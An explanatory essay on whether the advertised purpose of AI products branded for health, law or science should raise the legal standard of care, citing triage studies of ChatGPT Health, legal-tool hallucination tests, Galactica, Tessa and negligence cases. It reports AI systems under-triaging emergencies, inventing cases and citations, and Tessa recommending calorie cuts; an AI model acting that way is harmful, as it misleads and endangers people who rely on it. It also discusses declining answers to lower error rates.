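# How an AI system's advertised purpose should set the standard of care for its errors

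## Selling an AI system for a particular job

Companies sell some artificial intelligence (AI) systems as general-purpose, meaning useful across many fields, and others as domain-branded, with one field, such as medicine, law or science, in the name or marketing. The same underlying model often runs both. A system's advertised purpose is the job the seller tells the public the system is for, through its name, marketing, demonstrations and instructions. The question of whether that purpose should make the seller answerable for more accuracy and more caution arises in several bodies of law.

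Branding AI systems for particular fields spread quickly in 2026. In October, Microsoft launched Copilot for Legal, with more than 20 skills for work such as contract review and drafting. Microsoft was the fourth AI giant in five months to build a legal line, according to Ambrogi's *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal* (2026). People were already asking ChatGPT health questions before its maker, OpenAI, launched a health product. OpenAI put their number at 230 million a week in January and more than 300 million by July, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

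Suppose a company sells the same language model as a general assistant, a health assistant, a legal research tool and a scientific writing assistant. The model makes three mistakes.

- A man types that he has had pressure in his chest and an ache in his left arm since lunch. The system tells him he has probably strained a muscle and should rest. He is having a heart attack.
- A lawyer asks for a decision to support a motion. The system supplies a case with a plausible name, court and year, which no court ever decided.
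- A doctoral student asks for a literature review. One of its claims rests on a paper that does not exist.

Each of them could have typed the same words into the general assistant, received the same reply and suffered the same harm. The company seems to owe more to the man who opened the health assistant than to a man who opened the general one, because he trusted it for its name. But the mistake is just as dangerous under either name, and the company knows that people ask its general assistant about chest pain.

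The example is tidier than the market in one respect, because real domain-branded products usually add something to the model. OpenAI's Astra for Law, released in September 2026, is the closest real case. It "is not a new model", writes Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research*: OpenAI wrapped its GPT-6 Astra model in a legal search index and a set of instructions for legal analysis. OpenAI also sells GPT-6 Astra without the wrapping, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* page describes it as built "for all the work businesses need to get done". The wrapping does make a difference. On 200 legal research questions, Astra for Law passed the correctness check on 54%, against 38.7% for the plain model with web search. A description can track a real improvement, in other words, and still leave the product failing 46% of a hard test in the field it names. (The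 test rewards finding the right authority and the right passage in it, so most failures need not be inventions.)

### What the sellers promise and what they disclaim

The health products carry the largest promises and the most explicit disclaimers, sometimes a few lines apart. In its launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (7 January 2026), OpenAI describes a dedicated space in ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records. The company reports that more than 260 physicians had commented on model outputs over 600,000 times and that it evaluated the model "against clinical standards". It calls the result "support that people can trust". The same announcement states that the product "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and supports clinicians without replacing them.

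These statements are hard to reconcile. OpenAI credits the physicians with shaping how urgently the system encourages a user to follow up with a clinician. To set that urgency, the system has to estimate how serious the symptoms are. Whatever the seller calls it, estimating the seriousness of chest pressure comes close to diagnosis.

Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare the same month. *Advancing Claude in healthcare and the life sciences* describes tools that let care providers, insurers and consumers use Anthropic's Claude models "for medical purposes". For care teams, Claude can sort patients' messages and pick out those that need immediate attention. For consumers, it can summarise a medical history and explain test results. On the same page, Anthropic says it designed Claude to add disclaimers, acknowledge uncertainty and direct users to health professionals for personal guidance.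 According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, both companies' terms of service go further, disclaiming liability for the accuracy of health-related outputs and stating that the products are not for diagnosis or treatment.

The buyer matters as well as the field, so "health assistant" is not a single advertised purpose. OpenAI sells a separate product, ChatGPT for Healthcare, to healthcare organisations. In November 2026, OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* advertised "improved clinical answers" in that product. Yet OpenAI tells patients at home not to use its consumer product for diagnosis. This difference is defensible because a hospital has clinicians to check the output and a patient at home does not.

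OpenAI also markets Astra for Law to professionals, in this case law firms and legal technology companies. In *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026), OpenAI describes the product as GPT-6 Astra with "settings, tools, and context tailored for professional legal work" and promises "legal-grade" trust and controls in the heading above that description. Selected firms use it through ChatGPT, and OpenAI's general guide for ChatGPT users, *Responsible and safe use*, advises them to check citations, open links and verify details before relying on an answer. A lawyer can do that in minutes, but the man with chest pain has no equivalent way to check the answer he gets.

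Prism, which OpenAI launched on 27 January 2026, is a free workspace for writing scientific papers with GPT-5.2, then the company's most advanced model for scientific reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing Prism* (2026) lists uses that include searching for relevant literature, adding it to a manuscript and handling citations, so the doctoral student's false citation would clearly fall within the advertised job. The announcement contains no warning about accuracy. The warning that covers this error is on a separate OpenAI help page, *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, which lists fabricated studies and citations among the errors ChatGPT can make.

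The line between a specialized product and a general one can also blur after launch. By July 2026 OpenAI had found that, among people with access to ChatGPT Health, more than 70% of health-related conversations took place outside the dedicated space, as when people mentioned an allergy while planning dinner. Users can now let ChatGPT draw on their connected records in any conversation, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), which also warns that ChatGPT "can still make mistakes" and urges people to verify important information. Any rule that attaches a higher duty to the health product now has to define where that product ends. A 2026 user who asks for a restaurant recommendation with his medication list connected would be a borderline case.

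### Three places where a purpose is stated

Everything so far comes from the provider, the firm that puts the system on the market under its own name. The provider chooses the product's name, writes its marketing, and can change either.

A deployer, meaning an organisation that uses the system in its own work or service, can add its own statement of purpose to the provider's. It does this mostly through a system prompt, which is a block of instructions the model receives before the user's first message, and through the name and branding it uses on its website. The legal technology companies Harvey and Legora are due to build on Astra for Law as deployers, and Anthropic invites healthcare startups to use Claude in tools that support chart reviews and clinical decisions. A deployer can narrow the provider's purpose, for example by telling the model to answer only questions about appointment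 times, or widen it by telling the model that it is an experienced cardiac nurse.

The system's statements about itself in conversation also bear on its advertised purpose. Anthropic's design claim about disclaimers and referrals belongs in this category because users read those sentences in the reply itself, as they are relying on it. A false statement that the system is a qualified nurse would belong here too.

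The statements can conflict. Imagine that the provider sells its general assistant with a warning against medical use, a clinic runs it under a nurse's name, and the man with chest pain asks whether he is talking to someone qualified. The system answers yes. Nobody wrote that answer, though the provider's training and the clinic's instructions both made it more likely. A court would have to decide whose statement it was. EU law covers part of the problem by defining "intended purpose" according to the provider's own instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documents, but this definition leaves the nurse persona and the "yes" to other rules.

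### Why a language model can be fluent and wrong

A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. The software picks one, appends it and runs the computation again. In training, developers adjust the model until it gives high probability to the words that people wrote in a very large collection of documents.

Training teaches a model form very well, because form repeats. Legal citations nearly always have the same parts, such as two party names, a volume number, an abbreviated series title, a page and a year. The facts about one obscure case may appear in the training text once, or never. When the lawyer's question calls for a citation, the model can fill each part with likely material, and the result looks just like a real one. No step checks whether the case exists. The model's confident tone is poor evidence of truth, because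 it also comes from the training text, where judges and textbook writers seldom sound doubtful about a citation. The missed emergency may have a similar source. Most sore arms in everyday writing turn out to be minor, so reassurance is a likely continuation.

Developers can reduce these errors by training a model further to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing, though they reward guessing if their scoring gives no credit for that answer. They can also attach a search tool that gives the model real documents to work from, as OpenAI did with Astra for Law. But the model still writes the sentence that connects a document to the question, and it can cite a real case for a proposition that the court never accepted.

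### The legal vocabulary

Since some errors will remain, courts have to decide which ones the seller pays for. Negligence law compensates people for harm caused by carelessness. The man with chest pain would have to show that the company owed him a duty of care, that it fell below the standard of care (the level of skill and caution the law requires), and that this caused his injury. For most activities the standard is what a reasonable person would do, and for surgery it is what a reasonably competent surgeon would do. A wrong answer does not prove negligence by itself. If the company tested the model on cardiac symptoms, fixed the errors it could and warned clearly about the rest, it may win even though the man was badly hurt.

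Under strict liability, an injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. When a bottle explodes in a customer's hand because of a flaw in the glass, the manufacturer pays even if it ran its factory impeccably. The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A product is defective, roughly, if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. The trial is about how the product performed rather than how the company behaved. Advertising can matter to both, because it is evidence of the skill the company claimed to have and it shapes how safe users expected the product to be.

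A warranty is a promise about what someone buys. The seller may make it expressly, or the law may imply it, as with a promise that goods will do the job they were bought for. A seller can break a warranty without being careless. A lawyer whose research tool invents a case might argue that the seller broke a warranty because the tool did not do the legal research he paid for.

Regulatory classification applies before anyone is hurt. A regulator sorts products into categories, often by purpose, and each category has its own duties, such as testing, documentation or approval before sale. A company that misclassifies a product is accountable to the regulator, but a person injured by the product does not automatically receive compensation.

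Claimants combine these theories. In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT talked him out of seeking care before a near-fatal blood clot in his lungs. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026), his claims include strict liability, negligence and practising medicine without a licence. OpenAI replied with an argument about purpose, saying that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. The events took place in 2025, before OpenAI sold any health-branded version of ChatGPT, so the harm he alleges came from the general assistant.

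Epstein Becker Green is more pessimistic about such users' prospects. The firm writes that a licensed clinician owes a patient professional duties and faces malpractice liability, while the contract alone governs a consumer's relationship with an AI platform. That overstates the contract's role, because the firm's article also lists consumer protection statutes that may apply whatever the contract provides, and Winters' negligence and strict liability claims do not depend on a contractual promise. But the firm is right that the terms of service are written to make the user responsible for checking.

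### Being accurate, and knowing when not to answer

A seller might owe two things: accurate answers, and a system that declines or escalates when it should. Declining means withholding a substantive answer, either by refusing or by responding "I don't know." Escalating means sending the user to a human professional or an emergency service.

The man with chest pain needed the system to recognise that it could not rule out a heart attack and to tell him to call an ambulance, which it could do without a correct diagnosis. Researchers have since tested this ability in ChatGPT Health. A system that sent everyone to hospital would never miss an emergency, but it would be useless to the many people with heartburn.

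Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, an error rate of 10%. Its maker then trains it to decline 150 of them, 80 that it got wrong and 70 that it got right. It now answers 850 questions with 20 errors, a rate of about 2.4%, even though it gives no correct answers that it didn't give before. Users avoid 80 wrong answers but lose 70 correct ones. Whether that is better for them depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which is far greater for a question about a heart attack than for one about a footnote.

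Sellers already treat accuracy and appropriate escalation as separate qualities. OpenAI lists them as distinct items in the physician-written scoring guides for its health models. In its marketing for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI quotes an executive at the software company Box, who found the model "better at declining to assert conclusions the documents didn't support". Because OpenAI chose the testimonial, it is weak evidence of how the model behaves, but it is good evidence that OpenAI now advertises the model's ability to decline.

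The kind of restraint that matters depends on the user. Escalating to a professional does little for the lawyer, because he already is one. A plain report that the search had found no such case would have helped him.

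## How accurate professionally branded AI systems have proved

### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said physicians had shaped how urgently the product tells people to see a clinician. Less than seven weeks later, a team led by researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published a test of that advice in *Nature Medicine*.

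In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 cases spanning 21 fields of medicine, each in two versions. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as blood tests and vital signs. They then varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative played the symptoms down, and whether the patient had trouble with insurance, transport or time off work. They collected 960 responses, one for each of the 60 versions under each of 16 combinations of these details.

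Each prompt required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four levels of urgency: monitor the problem at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians used clinical guidelines to set the correct answers, accepting a single level for half the vignettes and either of two neighbouring levels for the other half.

In the vignettes with one correct level of care, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), each time advising a visit within 24 to 48 hours. It recommended more urgent care than necessary in 83 of 128 responses about problems that patients could manage at home (64.8%), mostly by one level, and sent none of those patients to an emergency department. It was much more accurate on cases between these extremes, at 93.0% for those that could wait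 weeks and 76.9% for those that needed a doctor within two days. In the *Peer Review File*, one of the journal's reviewers considered the design rigorous and thought that this tendency to recommend intermediate levels of care probably reflected the training data.

The 64 emergency responses come from four vignettes about only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a complication of diabetes in which acid builds up in the blood). Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. In its explanations, ChatGPT Health called the asthma patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but discounted it because he could still speak in full sentences. It missed no emergencies in 128 further responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. Pooling the two sets would give an under-triage rate of 17%. The 52% figure is therefore the failure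 rate on two illnesses where the danger depends on how the patient's condition is developing, not an estimate of how many emergencies the product misses overall.

The over-triage rate also depends on what information the user can supply. ChatGPT Health over-triaged in 34.4% of its responses about minor problems when the prompt included measurements, and in 95.3% when it did not. Few people at home have blood results, so the rate for them would be closer to the higher figure.

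Reassurance from friends or family affected the system's recommendations, but less than the press coverage implied. Girish Nadkarni, the senior author, told Fox News that after a relative said it was nothing serious, the system became "nearly 12 times more likely to downplay" symptoms. That figure is an odds ratio for any change of recommendation, and it applies only to vignettes with two acceptable levels of urgency. In those, the share of responses that changed rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. Of the 40 changes in total, 21 were towards less urgent care. Race, sex and barriers to care had no statistically significant effect, but the study was too small to rule out a meaningful one.

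ChatGPT Health can show a banner linking to a suicide and crisis line, but researchers found that it appeared inconsistently. For a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when he described only his symptoms, but in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results. Across 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, it appeared for only four. It also appeared more reliably for a patient who had not considered a method than for patients who had named one, even though patients who have a method in mind are at greater clinical risk.

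### The dispute over the 52% figure

Some of the measured failure may come from the way the test collected answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues made ChatGPT Health choose a letter, told it to rely only on the message, and prohibited clarifying questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 vignettes to six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, changing the format but not the medical facts. They reported no funding and no competing interests.

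On the four emergency vignettes, the six models under-triaged in 17% of responses in the original format. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer in prose, the rate rose to 50%. When the models had to answer the same rewritten messages with a single letter, it was 21%. The scorers, two language models, classed every under-triaged prose answer as advising a visit within 24 to 48 hours. The typical reply to the patient with ketoacidosis and no laboratory results was to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't check. That advice is sensible, but none of the four letters on the scale matches it. Of all the prose answers, 60% made the urgency depend on information the model didn't yet have.

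Fraile Navarro and colleagues had made a stronger claim in an earlier version, blaming the evaluation format and "not model capability" in its title. They based that version on 17 cases they had generated themselves, on which models did better with patient-style messages than with the exam format. On the original vignettes, models were less accurate with prose (78.7%) than with the exam format (81.8%), so the researchers narrowed their claim.

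The researchers could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in Australia. But the two data sets can be compared case by case in the one format they share. The table shows how many responses recommended the emergency department, which was the correct answer in every case.

| Emergency | ChatGPT Health | Six general models |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack, with measurements | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 |
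| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with blood tests | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 |

The comparison is rough because ChatGPT Health answered all 16 variants of each vignette, including those with a reassuring relative, while the general models answered only the plain variant, twice each. But format can't explain the first row, since the format was the same. Six models sold for general use sent the man with rising carbon dioxide to hospital every time, while ChatGPT Health usually did not.

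Physicians disagree about whether the asthma case was an emergency. The physician who audited answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think it clearly was. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay such a patient, and Ramaswamy told NBC News, as Medical Economics reports, that any doctor would send "that patient" to the emergency room. The question looks arguable when the case lists only symptoms, but much less so when it includes measurements, because someone breathing hard in an asthma attack should be clearing carbon dioxide from the blood, and a rising level suggests that he is tiring.

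eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson responded to the test by telling CNBC that the tool is meant for continuing conversations in which users ask follow-up questions and add context. That is a fair criticism of a test that banned questions, but it does not show that the tool does better in conversations.

*ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) describes another *Nature Medicine* study, in which members of the public talked to chatbots about scripted medical problems. Participants identified the condition about a third of the time, and 43% made the right decision about what to do next. One participant wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had", and the chatbot told him to go to the emergency room. Another described the same scenario without that phrase and was told to take aspirin and stay home.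 OpenAI objected that the study used an older version of ChatGPT. People leave things out, so a good system has to detect what is missing. In *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of triage advice for patients, models chose the right action 66.9% of the time with enough information and 33.5% of the time without it.

The dispute leaves the crisis alerts untouched. The two versions of the pills vignette had the same format, and only the laboratory results differed.

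### Tests of later versions

After the study, OpenAI kept access limited for several months. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), published in June, covers GPT-5.5 Instant, the model then available to free users. A panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses in all, comparing the models' responses with those of other physicians who had unlimited time and internet access, and rated the new model higher. The panel also found that it missed fewer warning signs than older models. OpenAI also reported that the share of health responses its automated monitors flagged for a possible factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months, but it gave no starting rate, so readers cannot tell how many errors remain. On 23 July, OpenAI began offering Health to adult users across the United States, with GPT-5.5 Instant for free accounts and the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol for paid ones.

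Outside evidence on GPT-5.5 is encouraging about the kind of case that caused most of the trouble. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* evaluates 150 responses per model to patients' questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4.7% of its responses, including four of the 50 to high-risk questions (8%). Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged in eight of those 50, and Grok 4.1 in eleven. The study tested ordinary ChatGPT on different questions, so it can't show how much the health product improved.

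General chatbots also did fairly well on psychiatric emergencies. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 chatbots on 112 vignettes and found that 23 of 415 responses to emergencies (5.5%) under-triaged the case. Of all errors, 97.1% were recommendations for more urgent care than the case required. The chatbots' stated confidence was high in all 23 missed emergencies, so it did not help identify them. The UK AI Security Institute funded the study, and Microsoft, which employs two of its authors, paid for the clinicians' ratings.

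*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), which covers 15,555 real health conversations with ChatGPT in four countries of the Global South, is less reassuring. It reports that safety did not improve as OpenAI upgraded its models. In most of the harmful cases, the user's conversation history already contained the information that would have prevented the harm. These findings do not necessarily contradict OpenAI's 71% figure, because a reply may contain no factual error and still be unsafe for a user who mentioned a relevant illness a month ago.

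### Epic's sepsis model and the Tessa chatbot

Medical software had the same gap between claimed and measured performance before chatbots arrived. Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital records software, sold a model that warned staff when a patient was likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic's documentation reported a probability of 0.76 to 0.83 that the model would rank a random patient who develops sepsis above one who doesn't, compared with 0.5 for guessing. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found a probability of 0.63. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all stays.

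Epic answered that the researchers had not tuned the model to their hospital as its guidance advised. In 2022 it released a redesigned version and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. That amounts to conceding that an accuracy figure measured at one hospital may not hold at the next. (Regulators have since pursued accuracy claims by Pieces Technologies, which sells AI summaries to hospitals, and by DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer".)

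A product can also change after the tests that support its claims, as Tessa did. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, offered Tessa as a chatbot for preventing eating disorders. University researchers had designed it with fixed, pre-written replies, and in a randomised trial with about 700 women it had reduced concern about weight and body shape. In May 2023, as the charity was closing its human helpline, an activist named Sharon Maxwell reported that Tessa had advised her to weigh herself weekly and eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day, which is dangerous advice for someone with an eating disorder. The charity took Tessa offline within about a day. Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, had added generative AI to it, so the public was using a different system from the one tested in the trial. The same problem now arises whenever a seller changes the model behind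 a branded assistant.

### Legal research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two dominant sellers of legal databases, responded to early scandals over invented cases by selling AI tools that answer from their own collections. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters told customers that its approach avoided hallucinations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?*, first released in 2024. They wrote just over 200 legal questions, some with false premises, and counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support it.

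Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and answered 65% accurately. Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, hallucinated on 33% and answered 42% accurately. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, hallucinated on 17% but gave incomplete answers or none on more than 60%, which shows how a system can have a low error rate because it declines to answer. The researchers compared these products with GPT-4, a general model of the same period, which hallucinated on 43%. The legal products made fewer false statements than GPT-4, but none came close to the accuracy advertised.

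Thomson Reuters objected that the first version of the study had tested Ask Practical Law AI, a tool for practical guidance, instead of Westlaw. The researchers replied that the company had refused them access to the Westlaw tool. The company then granted access, and the Westlaw result was worse. Thomson Reuters also said that its own testing, on questions like those its customers ask, showed about 90% accuracy. LexisNexis said it had promised only that linked citations would lead to real documents. That matches the advertisement's literal wording, but a lawyer who reads "hallucination-free" may well expect the real document to support the answer too.

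General models had nearly caught up with specialised legal products by 2025. The testing company Vals AI put 200 legal research questions to three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), to ChatGPT with web search, and to practising lawyers. In its October 2025 report on legal research, all four AI systems scored between 74% and 78% overall and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT was about as accurate as the legal products, but they cited better authority, averaging 76% on that measure against 70% for ChatGPT. Vendors chose whether to take part, and neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters did, so the report does not cover the products that Stanford had criticised.

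*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment in which law students completed realistic assignments with no AI, with OpenAI's general model o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves documents. Both systems made the students faster and improved their work. The general model improved their analysis more but also introduced invented material, while students using Vincent AI produced about as little invented material as those working without AI.

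Astra for Law also fits this pattern. It outperformed the same model with ordinary web search, so a good legal index still helps a lot when the underlying model is the same.

### Scientific assistants

Meta released Galactica on 15 November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT. Meta had trained it on 48 million papers, textbooks, reference works and other scientific documents. Meta said on its website that Galactica could summarise academic literature, solve mathematical problems, write encyclopaedia articles and produce scientific code. The accompanying paper by Taylor, Kardas and colleagues proposed language models as a new interface for science.

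Scientists who tried the public demonstration soon got fluent nonsense, including invented papers credited to real researchers and an encyclopaedia article on the history of bears in space. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked it about subjects he knew and found the answers wrong or biased but authoritative in tone. Meta withdrew the demonstration after three days but left the model available for researchers to download. The site had accurately warned that language models can hallucinate, but the warning did little to offset a page inviting people to have the system write their literature reviews.

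Galactica's makers hoped that training on scientific text would give the model reliable scientific knowledge, including references. But a model that writes scientific references from memory invents some of them, just as it does with legal citations. In 2025, Linardon and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a general model then a year old, for literature reviews on three mental health conditions. Of its 176 citations, 35 (about 20%) were to papers that don't exist. The rate was 6% for depression, which has a vast literature, and close to 30% for binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder.

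AI systems work much better when they search before they write. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built OpenScholar, which looks up passages in 45 million open-access papers before it answers. Asai, He and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that it cited as accurately as human experts, while GPT-4o without search invented between 78% and 90% of its citations on the same kind of task. They were testing their own system, and GPT-4o was by then an old model.

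*Comparative Analysis of Six Large Language Models' Generative Ability*, a smaller outside comparison, also supports the value of search. It had six systems write about eye surgery and scored their references on whether they existed and were relevant. OpenEvidence, a question-answering tool for physicians that works from published medical research, did best on citations. It didn't stand out on organisation, where four of the six systems tied.

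A cited paper can exist and still not support the claim it is cited for. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used an automated checker they built, SourceCheckup, and found that about 30% of the individual medical statements GPT-4o made with web search were not supported by the sources it cited. For the doctoral student with the false reference, search removes the error that is easiest to catch, a citation to a paper that does not exist. Unsupported claims take longer to find because someone has to read the cited paper.

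### Whether a domain label predicts accuracy

Professional branding alone predicts very little about accuracy. On the 60 plain triage vignettes, ChatGPT Health chose an acceptable level of urgency 80.0% of the time, and the six general models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested in the same format averaged 81.8%. In a Stanford test of both kinds of product on 100 medical cases, neither kind consistently ranked above the other, according to Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026). AMBOSS LiSA, a clinical assistant, scored 62.3%, followed by the general model Gemini 2.5 Pro at 59.9%, the clinical product Glass Health at 59% and GPT-5 at 58.3%.

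OpenEvidence, which its maker calls a "specialized clinical model", has been at the centre of the argument over specialised tools in 2026. A comparison in *Nature Medicine* found that general models, including Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, beat both OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert, another specialist tool, on popular medical benchmarks. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* recounts that OpenEvidence accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest and replied that the benchmarks were contaminated, meaning that the general models had probably seen the questions in training. Contamination is a serious objection to the general models' high scores, but it doesn't explain OpenEvidence's low score on the same questions.

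*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) found the opposite. Experts rated answers to questions that had arisen during patient care, and they preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rating it higher for accuracy, clinical usefulness and the quality of its sources. Some of the raters already used OpenEvidence and may have favoured its answers because the style was familiar.

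An older and narrower study had the opposite result. *Evaluating ChatGPT-4o and OpenEvidence for Structural Heart Disease Support* found that ChatGPT-4o was 2.5 times as likely as OpenEvidence to give a fully accurate answer about heart valve treatments. The confidence interval ran from 1.02 to 6.14, so the true advantage could be almost nothing.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Exam-style benchmarks mostly test a model's existing knowledge and reasoning, and the newest general models are very strong at both. Questions from the clinic often depend on a recent trial or guideline, which gives an advantage to tools that retrieve the right document. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* (Wang and Chen, 2026) tested the effect of retrieval by giving general models the three most relevant articles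 from PubMed, the main database of medical papers, and accuracy rose by 23%. A general model with a good search tool gets much of the same benefit, even if it isn't marketed as a medical product.

AI systems with medical labels can err in opposite directions. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), two of whom had also worked on the original ChatGPT Health study, ran a structured triage test prompted by that study's result. OpenEvidence's errors leaned towards more urgent care, while ChatGPT Health's errors on emergencies leaned towards less urgent care. Both products carry a medical label, so OpenEvidence's caution must come from how its company built it. OpenEvidence also declines some requests outright. A journal review titled *OpenEvidence* notes that it rejects a request for a poem about medicine as out of scope. Refusing to write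 a poem is much easier than recognising a clinical question that the evidence can't answer.

Specialised products built on general models can also fall behind newer ones, because their makers have to choose a model, test it and keep it in place for a while. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares Doctorina, a clinical product, with physicians and with general models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers ran the general models in August 2026, while the part of Doctorina that acted as the doctor used OpenAI's o3, from April 2025.

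## Negligence law: judged by the skill one claims

ChatGPT Health chose an acceptable level of urgency about as often as general models did, so users could infer little from its name about how well it would perform. The name can still change the standard of care a court applies to the seller, because in negligence a court can judge people by a skill they have only claimed to have. Lawyers call claiming such a skill "holding out".

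Suppose a neighbour offers to look at a man's sore arm and mentions that he is a nurse. The neighbour didn't have to help, but he has now taken on the task and told the man how much skill to expect. The man relies on him and doesn't ring a doctor. If the arm turns out to be broken and the man sues, the court compares what the neighbour did with what a competent nurse would have done, even if the neighbour has only worked as an ambulance driver.

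The chest-pain case follows the same steps. The company takes on the task when its system answers instead of declining. Branding is irrelevant at this step because in California anyone who takes action affecting another person's safety must do so reasonably, according to Advocate Magazine's *Absent a special relationship between plaintiff and defendant*. The company then claims skill through the product's name and marketing. The man relies on the reply by staying at home. If he would have stayed at home anyway, the reply did not cause his injury and he loses.

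### The American and English tests

American courts often start from section 299A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of judge-made law. A person who practises a profession or trade must use the skill and knowledge that its members normally have, unless he "represents that he has greater or less skill". Someone who claims a specialist's skill is therefore held to it, while an admitted beginner owes less. OpenAI seeks the lower standard by stating that ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis, but the same announcement advertises how physicians shaped the product. Section 299A has no rule for a seller who claims more skill and less skill at once, so a court would have to decide what an ordinary user understood from the whole announcement.

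Experience alone does not count as a claim to skill. In *Hartig v. Francois* (Supreme Court of Iowa, 1997), a man who normally fitted stone veneer to houses helped his son finish a large retaining wall above the Mississippi. The wall collapsed because the son had chosen stones too small for its height. The father was the most experienced worker there and organised the others each day, but he had never claimed to know how to design such walls, so the court judged him as a labourer and he won. The court added that a person must also use any superior knowledge he actually has, whether or not he advertised it. A company that knows its model misses heart attacks therefore cannot ignore that fact just because it sells the model as a general assistant.

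The English test comes from Mr Justice McNair's directions to the jury in *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee*, a 1957 Queen's Bench case. John Bolam received electroconvulsive therapy for depression, in which a current through the brain causes a convulsion. His doctor gave him no muscle relaxant and had staff restrain him only lightly, and the convulsion drove both thigh bones through his hip sockets. McNair told the jurors to compare the doctor with an ordinary skilled person "exercising and professing to have that special skill". He added that a doctor who follows a practice accepted by a responsible body of doctors is not negligent merely because other doctors disagree, and the jury found for the hospital.

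McNair's wording covers people who both exercise a skill and profess to have it. A general assistant that answers a question about chest pain exercises something like medical skill without professing it, and most of the argument about general chatbots concerns such cases. McNair also warned the jurors not to look at a 1954 treatment through "1957 spectacles". AI practice changes much faster than psychiatry did, so a court considering a conversation from 2025 would have to work out what a careful company could have done then, before GPT-5.5 or the published triage tests existed.

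English judges have been less willing to raise the standard because of what a defendant advertises. *Ashcroft v Mersey Regional Health Authority*, a 1983 ear surgery case, confirms that someone who claims a special skill is held to a higher standard than someone who does not. But a year later Mr Justice Webster declined to hold a firm to the superior skill it had advertised, and applied the standard of the ordinary competent practitioner. On this approach, a product with "health" in its name could be judged by the standard of doctors or triage nurses, while a phrase like "legal-grade" would do little to raise the standard.

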